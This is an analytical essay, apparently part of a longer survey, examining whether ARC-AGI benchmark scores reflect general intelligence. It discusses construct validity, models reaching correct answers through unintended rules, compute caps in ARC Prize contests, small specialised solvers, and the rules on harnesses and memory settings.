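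Before blaming a low score on the setup, a critic should check whether the model can describe the grid correctly and recall its earlier reasoning. If it can, problems with perception and memory don't explain the score. The model's budget should also be at least what it would cost to hire a person, which ARC Prize put at about $5 per grid puzzle. If the model still fails, and people with good reasons to raise its score have tried general methods without success, the failure reflects a limitation of that model, though the next one might succeed.

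By that standard, GPT-4o really was bad at ARC-AGI-1. Chollet and colleagues estimated that reaching 85% with a method like Greenblatt's would cost millions of dollars for 100 tasks, or tens of thousands per task. More spending can always raise a lower bound, but an ability that costs thousands of times as much as hiring a person is missing for most practical purposes. The host of The Cognitive Revolution accepted a version of this standard when he argued that a method's use of brute force wouldn't matter much in practice if the method became fast and cheap enough to compete with people.

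ARC-AGI-2 is likely another example. In *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, Trelis reports that two researchers spent about three months on Greenblatt's general approach and solved two of the 120 semi-private tasks (1.67%). The contest's small budget may have contributed to the low score. But GPT-5.6 now scores above 90% on the benchmark, whose puzzles are still grids, so the format can't have been what made them so hard for earlier systems. Kamradt describes a different failure in early tests of ARC-AGI-3, where models misidentified the game as Pac-Man or Battleship and didn't correct the mistake. More memory might even make this problem worse.

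It is still hard to decide which kinds of help are fair. A useful criterion is whether the help would work on tasks its author never had in mind. OpenAI's memory settings meet this criterion, since the company uses them in ChatGPT and its coding tool, but handwritten examples of how to solve ARC puzzles don't. Greenblatt's method had both kinds of help. Generating many programs and checking them works on any problem with a fast automatic check, but much of his prompt was specific to grids, and the 43% score doesn't show how much each part contributed.

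A harness that the model itself improves is harder to classify. Karten (2026) reports in *Continual Harness* that one such system was about as efficient as a hand-built harness on two earlier games. Karten then tried it on the public games of ARC-AGI-3. If the software starts without knowledge of the games and the model works out what to add while playing, the additions are specific to the test, but the model deserves the credit for them.

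## The case that no single benchmark can measure general intelligence

Both arguments so far assume that a good test, run under fair conditions, could measure how close AI is to general intelligence. Other researchers doubt this. They think a score on one set of tasks, high or low, is evidence about those tasks and little else.

### The museum of everything

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) takes its title from a children's book in which Grover, from Sesame Street, visits a museum that is supposed to hold everything in the world. One of its doors is marked "Everything Else" and leads outside. Raji and colleagues think AI researchers treat some benchmarks like that museum. Any set of test tasks is finite and reflects its makers' choices and the time and place they worked in, so it can't stand for an ability as broad as understanding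 images or language.

The main examples are ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tests. The ImageNet team took its categories from a database of English words that other researchers had built for a different purpose. About 45% of the photographs came from the United States and 1% from China. GLUE's creators asked colleagues for suggestions, received 30, and chose among them partly on practical grounds such as licensing. Neither team worked from a theory of what seeing or understanding involves. Yet in January 2021 Microsoft called a model's above-human score on SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor, "an important milestone toward general AI".

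ARC-AGI avoids some of this criticism because Chollet started from a theory and chose tasks to fit it. But its puzzles and games all take place on small grids with exact rules. Raji and colleagues were discussing claims about one broad skill at a time and set general intelligence aside. If ImageNet can't represent vision as a whole, it is even harder to see how a set of grid puzzles could represent every mental ability.

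A small test can measure a broad ability if scores on it predict performance elsewhere, which researchers can check. A teacher can infer from 20 sums that a child knows how to add, because children who get those right nearly always get other sums right. Taken too far, the argument that benchmarks are finite would rule out school exams too. Raji and colleagues are more pessimistic about general benchmarks. They would reserve benchmarks for narrow, practical tasks and study broader abilities in other ways, such as analysing a system's errors, instead of repairing or enlarging the general benchmarks.

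### How often benchmark creators check

Psychologists check a test's construct validity by asking whether it covers all the important parts of an ability, whether its scores agree with those of other tests of the same ability, and whether the scores predict later performance. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well the creators of language-model benchmarks support their claims. The researchers began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and used a keyword search to narrow them to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, cut these to 522. A group of 29 experts kept 445 of those and answered 21 questions about each paper.

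| What the paper did | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what it was testing | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the test measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared the test with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Most papers defined their target, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of all the papers had a widely accepted definition. The choice of questions can also mislead. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses a mathematics exam which students take without a calculator. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how it handles larger numbers.

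These percentages are rough. Two experts read a sample of 46 papers and agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also left out benchmarks that companies and foundations publish themselves. ARC Prize does better than most of the papers on definitions and human testing, but worse on uncertainty, since it runs each model only once.

### Right answers from the wrong rules

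The most direct evidence on ARC-style puzzles comes from ConceptARC, a benchmark of 480 puzzles in the same format, with 30 for each of 16concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) explains that its designers made it because many of the original ARC tasks were hard even for people, and because a system that solves one task about "inside" may still have a poor grasp of the concept.

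In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for the rule behind each answer as well as the answer itself. They sorted the rules by hand into those the task designers intended, unintended ones that still fit the worked examples, and ones that didn't fit.

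In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the input, and each colour is represented by an arbitrary number. Claude got the right answer with a rule that finds the numbers that appear least often, sorts them and returns the second smallest. That rule could fail if someone swapped red for blue.

o3 got 75.6% of the answers right when it was given the grids as text and could run Python code, compared with 73% for people who saw the puzzles as images. About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule. The share was about the same for Gemini, 19% for Claude and 7% for people.

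A model's stated rule may not be how it found the answer, but the rule and the answer matched in more than 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked. The human figure is less certain because about 19% of the rules that went with people's correct answers were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those were unintended, the human share would be 26%, close to o3's. Leaving them out is more reasonable and gives about 9%.

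It is debatable whether using an unintended rule is a failing. A solver who picks a pattern that is in the examples has made no logical error. People also saw colours instead of digits, so they could not take shortcuts based on them. Beger and colleagues accept that people might take similar shortcuts if they worked from the digits. They object to treating a high score as proof that a model reasons with humanlike abstractions, and that inference is wrong for about a quarter of o3's correct answers.

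In a preliminary follow-up, the team replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "?" and gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the public ARC-AGI tasks. In two runs on ARC-AGI-1, its scores fell from 77% and 81% to 63% and 67%. On ARC-AGI-2, they fell from about 23% to 17% and 13%. Beger and colleagues take this as a sign that training on ARC tasks has made the model depend on the usual digits. But models may also read strings of punctuation less reliably than numbers, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

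With images, by contrast, accuracy alone understated how often the models understood the puzzles. Gemini produced the correct grid for 5.8% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 23.5%. For o3 the figures were 29.2% and 40.0%, and for Claude 6.9% and 14.4%. The models often got the size of the grid wrong, which made the answer incorrect even when they had understood the puzzle.

Another way to find out whether a model has the right rule is to test it on more grids. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new puzzles for the same 16 concepts and used it to make 1,600 tasks with ten test grids each. They tested only open-weight models. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the grids, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the tasks. Occasional errors in applying the right rule explain part of the difference. A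 model that has the right rule and applies it correctly 90% of the time will get all ten grids right only 35% of the time. Some of the rest probably comes from rules that work on some grids and fail on others.

The 63.5% is also an average of very different results. Qwen solved 83% of the grids for the concept "center" and 33% of those for "count". If averaging loses this much detail within one family of simple puzzles, it will lose far more in a test of general intelligence.

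### Ten abilities and one total

The obvious remedy is to test many abilities separately, as psychologists do with people. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches a well-educated adult in the range and level of its mental skills. They take their list of skills from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing which human test scores tend to rise and fall together. They give each of ten abilities 10 points, and a system that scores all 100 counts as AGI.

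| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Each ability has smaller parts. On-the-spot reasoning is worth 10 points: 2 for deduction, 4 for induction (working out a rule from examples), 2 for understanding what other people believe, and 1 each for planning and for adapting to unstated rules. GPT-5 earned 7 of the 10, losing 2 on induction and 1 on adapting to unstated rules. Hendrycks and colleagues place ARC-AGI under on-the-spot reasoning, so even a perfect score on it could contribute at most a tenth of the total.

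Reading the total as general intelligence assumes that the abilities psychologists found in people are also the right ones for machines, and that strength in one can make up for weakness in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the second assumption, because a sum can hide the absence of an ability. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They point out that a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores. The total also depends heavily on how the scores are combined. If we multiplied GPT-5's ten scores and took the tenth root, a standard alternative to the ordinary average, its single zero would reduce the total from 57 to 0.

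*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with fixing its ten areas in advance, which prevents a developer from passing by choosing favourable ones. But it notes that breadth in this definition means covering those areas, not coping with new conditions. Chollet considers the ability to cope with new conditions to be most of intelligence.

### Comparing machines with a sample of people

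*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, scores ten faculties separately and does not combine them into a total. The faculties include attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking). Evaluators would give a system several private tasks for each faculty, and give the same tasks under the same conditions to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The system's score on a faculty would be the share of those adults it outperforms, so a system that beats 70% of them on memory tasks would be at the 70th percentile for memory.

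This is evidence about general ability only if the ten faculties cover what people need to deal with the world. Burnell and colleagues present that as a hypothesis, and nobody has tested it, because the profiles in their paper are of hypothetical systems. Existing benchmarks hardly cover attention, learning, metacognition or social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a Kaggle contest to create the missing tests.

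### Rating the demands of each question

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, start from the questions. Their method, ADeLe, has 18 scales for the demands that a question can make, such as logical reasoning, understanding other minds or knowledge of natural science. GPT-4o follows a written guide to rate each question from 0 to 5 or more on every scale. The team applied this to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. They then measured a model's ability on one scale as follows:

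1. They selected the questions for which no other demand was higher than the one on that scale.
2. They calculated how often the model succeeded at each level of demand.
3. They fitted a falling S-shaped curve to the results. The model's ability is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, and it answered 62% of the selected questions correctly. If someone added hundreds of copies of the hardest questions, its percentage would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. The ratings also show that some benchmarks test more than their creators intended. For example, a set of civil-service exam questions meant to measure logical reasoning also places considerable demands on several other abilities.

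ADeLe is based on the assumption that a model's success depends mainly on how its abilities compare with a question's demands, so that results carry over to new questions. To test this, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict from the ratings alone whether a given model would answer a given question correctly. They measured how often the program ranked a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50% for guessing. It averaged 84% on questions like those in its training, 81% on new kinds of task and 75% on new benchmarks. The drop was larger for reasoning models.

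This is the best answer so far to Raji and colleagues. A finite set of questions helped predict results outside the set, and the accuracy of the predictions gives some idea of how far we can generalise from the set. But the study used only text, with few spatial or social questions. The 18 scores also don't establish which abilities a system needs, or at what level, to count as generally intelligent.

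### What a failure can prove

Benchmark builders can fairly reply that a narrow test may be able to disprove a system's general intelligence, even though it can't prove it. If a company says its model can do anything an ordinary person can, one kind of puzzle that people find easy and the model can't solve refutes the claim. Chollet's criterion for AGI, that nobody can find such tasks any more, relies on the same logic. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise usually treat success on a particular dataset as "necessary but not sufficient" for having the ability it tests.

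The reply depends on the test being fair. Suppose, with invented numbers, that we start at even odds on whether a system is generally intelligent and give it an easy test, first in a clear format and then in an awkward one:

| | Clear format | Awkward format |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a general system passes | 95% | 60% |
| Chance that a narrower system passes | 40% | 25% |
| Our belief that it is general, after a pass | 70% | 71% |
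| Our belief that it is general, after a failure | 8% | 35% |

In the clear format, a failure is much stronger evidence than a pass. The awkward format removes most of that difference by making a failure weaker evidence, while the value of a pass stays almost unchanged. In the ConceptARC results with images, for example, many of the wrong answers came from models that had stated the right rule. Benchmark builders therefore have to do more to rule out problems with the setup when they use failures as evidence than when they report successes.

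People fail easy tests too. They got 27% of the ConceptARC grids wrong, although the designers meant the puzzles to be simple. A few mistakes therefore don't prove that a system lacks general intelligence. It has to fail consistently at something most people can do. The same caution applies to DeepMind's profiles, which count a score below the human median on any faculty as a significant weakness. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Even with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, only about one in eleven would be. Since most generally intelligent people are below the median at something, only a score far below almost everyone's would be good evidence that a machine lacks general intelligence.

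A failure is also evidence mainly against the system that failed. GPT-4o's poor results on ARC-AGI-1 were much weaker evidence about larger or differently trained models, which were the subject of the claim that progress had stalled.

The leading models' high scores on all three versions of ARC-AGI are some evidence of general intelligence, but each further success adds little because the tests have so much in common. A model that does well on one set of grid puzzles is likely to do well on the next. A good result on long-term memory, where GPT-5 scored zero, would be more informative.

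## What limits on computing power do to the results

An entry in the ARC Prize contest can spend about 20 cents on computing power for each puzzle. OpenAI's o3 used thousands of dollars' worth per puzzle to get its high score on ARC-AGI-1. A low contest score could therefore mean that current AI lacks the ability to solve the puzzles, or that it can solve them only by spending more than 20 cents on each.

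### Two readings of a small budget

The argument for capping computing power starts from Chollet's point, repeated by Case and Danger, that a search with no intelligence could solve any task if its resources were unlimited. On a grid puzzle, software could run every possible program, shortest first, until one turned every example input into the right output. A rule that takes 200 bits to write down could require up to 2^200 attempts, far more than any computer could make. But with no limit on attempts, the software would eventually find a program that fits, without any notion of an outline or a colour. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* accordingly treats efficiency as part of intelligence and plots scores against cost.

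This shows that a test needs a limit, but not what the limit should be, and the foundation has used very different ones. Chollet and colleagues described the 2025 Grand Prize as requiring 85% at about $2.50 a task. But the contest machines provided about $50 of computing power for 240 hidden puzzles, or $0.21 each. The leaderboard's cap of $10,000 for 120 puzzles allows $83 each. The theory behind the benchmark gives no basis for choosing among these figures, since Chollet's formula measures information, not money.

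People who think scaling works can argue that a score earned under a spending limit reflects current prices. o3 passed 85% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024 at a cost of $4,500 a task, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on the benchmark. A year later, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 a task, almost 390 times less. A contest with a limit of $20 a task would have excluded o3 but allowed GPT-5.2 Pro, even though the benchmark was the same.

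The survey attributes most of that fall to less parallel sampling, meaning the newer system generates fewer separate answers per puzzle. Perhaps o3 generated far more answers than it needed, in which case $4,500 overstates what the ability cost even in 2024. Or perhaps GPT-5.2 Pro was more likely to be right on each attempt, which would be a real gain in efficiency.

If scores under a computing limit are low because systems lack an ability, they should stay low until someone has a new idea, however good the available models become. If they are low because computing is expensive, they should follow the scores of expensive systems after a delay.

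### The contest record

| Contest | Hardware and time | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, ARC-AGI-1 | half the computing power of 2025, 12 hours | 53.5% |
| 2025, ARC-AGI-2 | four Nvidia L4 chips, 12 hours | 24.03% |
| 2026, ARC-AGI-2 | four Nvidia L4 chips, 12 hours | 91.25% |
| 2026, ARC-AGI-3 | one larger chip, 9 hours | 72.56% |

The 2024 figure comes from the ARChitects, the highest-scoring team that published its code. In 2025 the foundation doubled the computing power but switched to much harder puzzles, and the top three entries scored 24.03%, 16.53% and 12.64%. ARC Prize announced that the four teams that passed 85% in 2026 shared a $150,000 bonus. Under the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the Grand Prize went to the best written account of a solution. The limits for the games come from *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), by a contestant whose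 entry scored 16.53 on the hidden games.

The 2026 entrants received no more computing power than the 2025 entrants, which makes the rise from 24% to 91% much more impressive than it would otherwise be. The *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (March 2026) and Nguyen and Trinh's *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (November 2026) describe the same four chips and 12 hours that entrants had in 2025.

The open-weight models did change. Nguyen and Trinh, who entered the contest, made 189 runs on the semi-private puzzles with three models. The oldest was the model behind NVARC, the NVIDIA entry that won in 2025. The other two were newer models from Alibaba's Qwen family.

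| Model and set-up | Semi-private score |
|---|---|
| NVARC, 4 billion parameters, as released | 28.96% |
| NVARC after further training and better scheduling | 33.06% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, 27 billion parameters, before the main improvements | 26.81% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, final set-up | 44.03% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, 125 billion parameters, final set-up | 56.67% |

The largest new model beat the improved version of the old one by about 24 points on identical hardware. But a better model wasn't enough on its own, since the 27-billion-parameter model began below the old specialised one and most of its later gain came from the way Nguyen and Trinh ran it. Open-weight models are available to every team, yet only four passed 85%. Nguyen and Trinh's best entry was about 35 points short of the winning score, which was measured on the fully private puzzles.

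The timing fits the interpretation based on price. In December 2025 the best commercial model scored 37.6% at $2.20 a task, and a year later several contest entries had more than doubled that score at about a tenth of the cost. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and the best contest entry matched that score within about five months.

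Vahdati and colleagues drew a different conclusion from results up to February 2026. Expensive systems had reached about 85% on ARC-AGI-2, while the best capped entries were at 16% to 24%, and they ask whether higher spending was closing the gap in reasoning or masking it. They also describe the drop in scores from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 as a sign of fundamental limitations. Ten months later, capped entries had closed most of that gap too. Chollet could still be right that this took new ideas, but the 24% reached in 2025 was a poor estimate of what was possible on those four chips.

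### Fitting a model into twelve hours

Nguyen and Trinh explain what the limit means in practice. The 240 hidden puzzles contain about 340 test inputs, and the 27-billion-parameter model generates about 490 tokens a second on the contest machine:

```
490 tokens per second × 43,200 seconds ≈ 21 million tokens
21 million tokens / 340 test inputs    ≈ 62,000 tokens per input
```

That allows one long attempt at each input but not two. Gemini 3 Deep Think's 138,000 tokens on a single ARC-AGI-1 puzzle would have used up two inputs' share. When Nguyen and Trinh's model ran out of tokens and had to answer immediately, it was rarely right, so their software starts a long first attempt at every input before any second attempt. After each answer, the model also writes a Python program for the same rule, and the software checks it against the worked examples. Programs that pass provide a second answer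 that is usually correct.

The final score of 44% was close to the 42.4% that ARC Prize had measured for the original model with no time limit, at $0.45 a task. Once Nguyen and Trinh had organised the work well, the cap no longer limited this model's score. Someone who saw only the earlier score of 26.81% could easily have blamed either the model or the cap.

The largest model is a mixture of experts, a network in which each token passes through only a few of many sections. Such a model computes quickly but has to keep every section in memory. To save memory, Nguyen and Trinh deleted about 42% of the sections, chosen partly by how often they were used on ARC puzzles. Together with other savings, this made room for 3.6 times as many tokens of work in progress, so the machine could work on more puzzles at once. This is clever engineering, but it has little to do with working out rules, and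 a chip with more memory would have made it unnecessary.

The time limit also affects which methods look good. Trelis found that asking a model to improve its programs becomes worthwhile only after it has written hundreds or thousands of them per puzzle. A 4-billion-parameter model can't write that many within the contest's time limit, so it does better by continuing to write new ones. With a larger budget, the ranking of the two methods could reverse. *Combining LLMs and Genetic Search for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes an entry that gives its language model at most 60% of the 12 hours, so that slow answers can't use up the time reserved for a search that evolves programs.

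A bigger problem for the first reading is that the cap covers only the final run. According to NVIDIA, long chains of reasoning didn't fit into the contest's running time, so the NVARC team did the reasoning beforehand and used it to produce artificial puzzles for training. The team trained on 3.26 million samples, many of them variations on the same puzzles. The *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* describes generating more than 2.3 million artificial puzzles for a model with only 200 million parameters. The contest doesn't count any of this computing power, or what companies used to pretrain the open-weight models.

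A tight limit on computing power stops teams from using more of it to gain skill during the test, but gives them a reason to gain that skill beforehand. They can do this by giving their systems more knowledge of the puzzles, which Chollet's formula penalises.

More training puzzles don't always help. Nguyen and Trinh generated 95,993 artificial puzzles and checked that simple shortcuts couldn't solve them. NVARC's model did no better when trained on these than when trained on 1,920 real ones. The artificial puzzles may have been too different from the real ones. The output grid had the same shape as the input in 10% of their examples, compared with 70% in the public evaluation puzzles.

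### Very small solvers

Test-time training, which means adjusting a model's parameters on the puzzle it is trying to solve, produced the top contest scores in both 2024 and 2025. The ARChitects' 2024 system worked roughly like this:

1. The team trained a language model to write grids as text.
2. For each hidden puzzle, the software trained the model again on that puzzle's worked examples.
3. It then searched for answers to which the model gave a high probability.
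4. It compared those answers across rotated and reflected versions of the puzzle, and chose the ones that stayed probable.

Three examples are very little to train on, but software can make practice puzzles from them by hiding each example's output in turn, and can make more by rotating the grids. Training on these puzzles lets a model learn while in use, an ability the foundation had said language models lacked.

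Some researchers have gone further and dispensed with the large model:

| System | Size | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million parameters | 45% | 8% |
| CompressARC | 76,000 parameters | 20–34% | 4% |
| Cognizant's transformer | 75 million parameters | 76% | 17% |
| AlexNot | no neural network | not given | 13.33% |

The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, starts with a draft answer and a set of numbers that serve as working notes. It updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats this up to 16 times. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and A. Gu, begins each puzzle with random parameters and uses no data from other puzzles. It searches for the shortest description of the examples, on the theory that a short description captures the rule.

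A small network can still take a long time to run. Chollet and colleagues report that CompressARC takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on one gaming graphics card. At that speed, 240 puzzles would take 80 hours, while the contest allows 48 chip-hours (four chips for 12 hours each).

Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network trained from scratch on ARC data. Training it and generating all its answers took a little over four hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. The ARC Prize contest has produced better results at this size. Its 2026 standings for ARC-AGI-2 include a 76-million-parameter model, also trained from scratch, that scored 35.69%.

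AlexNot is the cheapest by far. It evolves programs that compress the examples, helped by hand-written detectors for patterns based on core knowledge. Case and Danger put its cost at $0.000035 a task, over 5,000 times less than the 2025 winner's. They also combined it with NVARC and scored 31.53% on the contest's public standings, which they take as evidence that the two approaches work better together. That evidence is weak because a lucky run of NVARC alone could have come close to the combined score. NVARC's released model averaged 28.96% for Nguyen and Trinh, and repeated runs of identical NVARC set-ups had a standard deviation of about 1.9 points.

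Small solvers show that scale isn't the only way to solve these puzzles, and Vahdati and colleagues see them as support for Chollet's view that intelligence is efficient learning. But the solvers are weak evidence about general intelligence, because their designers knew what the test looked like. For example, Cognizant's team built the grids' two-dimensional layout into the network, so part of the network's efficiency comes from the engineers' knowledge.

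The small networks also did much worse on the harder puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Cognizant's score fell to less than a quarter of its ARC-AGI-1 level, and the Tiny Recursive Model's to less than a fifth. The survey reports that scores fall by a factor of two to three for every kind of system. That was no longer true by July 2026, when The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2. The large model's gains, whether from size or training, carried over to the harder puzzles much better than the small networks' did.

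Small solvers may be more informative about the benchmark than about intelligence. CompressARC solves at least a fifth of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles without training on anything beforehand. The puzzles it solves therefore can't require broad abilities, and solving them doesn't show that a commercial model has such abilities. The puzzles that every small solver fails would be a better test of large models.

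A method can still be general when the program it produces is narrow. Case and Danger built a second version of AlexNot that recovers known equations in physics, the life sciences and business from sparse, noisy measurements. This is the right kind of test, and it would be more convincing if the same software handled both the contest tasks and equation recovery without redesign. A contest score can't be used to test for this generality, because every contest task is a grid puzzle or a small game.

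### Scores plotted against cost

A single score doesn't show whether more computing power would have raised it. Cognizant's network solved 44% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in about 17 minutes and 76% in a little over four hours, while a group of eight such networks solved 80%. The first increase, about 14 times the computing time, gained 32 percentage points. If eight networks need eight times as much computing as one, the next increase was eightfold and gained only 4 points, so the curve had nearly flattened.

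According to ARC Prize, this is the typical shape when companies' models reason for longer. The shape helps to decide between the two readings of a low score. If a model's curve flattens far below human level, more money won't help that model in that set-up, and something else is missing. If the curve is still rising steeply at the cap, the score mostly reflects the budget. Some curves fall between those cases, such as Greenblatt's for GPT-4o, which kept rising, but very slowly.

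The cost of each solved puzzle is also informative. *Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026) presents a method for structuring a model's reasoning and compares it with other expensive systems from mid-2026. In the table, the last column is the cost per task divided by the share of tasks solved:

| System on ARC-AGI-2 | Score | Cost per task | Cost per solved puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 contest winner | 24% | $0.20 | $0.83 |
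| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 | $2.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 | $5.85 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | 54% | $31 | $57 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 | $16 |
| Symbolica's system, using Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.28% | $6.94 | $8.14 |
| *Think Through a Bottleneck*, using Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.8% | $3.98 | $4.53 |
| Imbue's system, using Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.1% | $8.71 | $9.16 |
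| 2026 contest winner | 91.25% | at most about $0.21 | $0.23 |

The mid-2026 comparison includes results on public puzzles, which the models may have seen in training, so small differences between those scores mean little. The costs vary far more than the scores. Gemini 3 Deep Think cost more than three times as much as the method in *Think Through a Bottleneck* and scored slightly lower.

Averages also don't show how much the last few points cost. Poetiq's harness raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 23 points for an extra $30 a task, or about $131 for each additional puzzle solved. Imbue's system used the same underlying model as *Think Through a Bottleneck* and scored 7.3 points higher, at about $65 for each additional puzzle solved. o3 had cost $4,500 a task on the easier benchmark, or roughly $5,000 per solved puzzle.

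Dollars are an imperfect measure of computing power. A commercial model's cost depends on what its developer charges, while the contest figure is an estimate of what the machine is worth.

Comparing models with people is harder still, because whether the best models are more efficient at ARC-AGI-1 puzzles currently depends on which estimate of human cost one accepts. The survey by Vahdati and colleagues lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 93.0% for $1.88 a task, less than half the roughly $5 that ARC Prize estimated for hiring a person. But the survey also describes even the most efficient frontier models as 20 to 40 times more expensive than human mental effort. At the prices it lists, that would value a person's effort at well under a dollar per puzzle.

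## Which models and surrounding software are allowed

ARC Prize restricts what may enter its tests as well as what entries may spend. The contests run offline and require open code, which keeps out the strongest commercial models, so contest scores don't measure how well the best models would play. The leaderboard tests those models, but when ARC-AGI-3 came out the foundation refused to use harnesses that people had built for the games. Its scores therefore leave out any gain from software made for the task.

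### What the contest rules hide

Scores from Prime Agent, an open-source harness for ARC-AGI-3, give some idea of how much the model matters. According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, its developers report 95.5% on the public games with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The paper's author adapted the harness to use an open-weight model, as the contest required, and scored between 0% and 0.27% on the hidden games. The games, hardware and time limit also changed, so the model explains only part of the drop. The author later reached 16.53% with redesigned software, which suggests that the original harness relied on abilities of Opus 5 that the open-weight model lacked.

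The rule on open code lets teams build on each other's work. A harness called the Duck won the first milestone prize of the 2026 contest with a score of 1.21%. Lencevicius (2026) reports in *When the harness decides success* that all three winners of the next milestone prize built on it. The top three entries in the final standings scored 72.56%, 71.16% and 59.30%, based on the margins in *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

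### The Duke harness

*ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation prohibits custom harnesses because it wants to test how a model handles something nobody prepared it for, like a person who walks into the testing centre for the first time. A harness can contain that preparation. For example, the foundation published one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves that people made. Less obviously, a designer who knows the games can choose the right tools or write a useful strategy into the harness, and the score then partly measures the designer's intelligence.

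The foundation also hired researchers to build general harnesses while they could see only three of the public games (LS20, FT09 and VC33), then tested the harnesses on the full public set. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of TR87, up from 0% without it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with and without the harness. The foundation concluded that engineered harnesses do well on games their designers have seen, but that this success does not carry over to other games.

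The example doesn't support that conclusion. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes TR87 as a known game and BP35 as an unfamiliar one, but neither was among the three games the researchers could see. The harness transferred to one and failed on the other, and two games are too few to show how often it would transfer.

The average over all the games is more informative. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists 50.2% on the public games for what appears to be the same harness. Suppose it got full marks on the three games its designers had seen. It must then have averaged about 43% on the other 22:

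```
(25 × 50.2 − 3 × 100) / 22 ≈ 43
```

Official scores at the time were below 1%, though those were on the hidden games. The contest results also show that software made for this benchmark can carry over to new games of the same kind, because teams built their systems for ARC-AGI-3 and the best still scored above 70% on unseen games. The foundation's other objection is that such software may be useless outside the benchmark, which these scores can neither confirm nor rule out.

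In October, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) published a much better test of transfer in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* Each model wrote its own harness, played five development games with it, and revised the code twice using the records of its play. The team then tested every version on 20 other public games not used in the revisions. Across 27 attempts, the two revisions raised the average score by 8.42 points on the development games but by only 2.80 on the others (95% interval −1.44 to 7.35). Before any revision, the two sets of games had almost the same average (26.1% and 24.5%), so the larger gain on the development games probably comes from tailoring the code to them. The foundation's worry is therefore reasonable, even though its own example was poor. The worry applies more to later adjustments than to a harness as a whole, since some of the models' harnesses scored close to 100%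 on games they were not adjusted for.

### The dispute over memory settings

The foundation's rule addressed help that people design for the games, but the dispute in July 2026 was about the ordinary settings of a commercial service. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the semi-private games, while Claude Opus 5 had just scored 30.2%. OpenAI replied that Sol had scored 38.3% on the public games with memory settings that kept its reasoning and summarised old moves.

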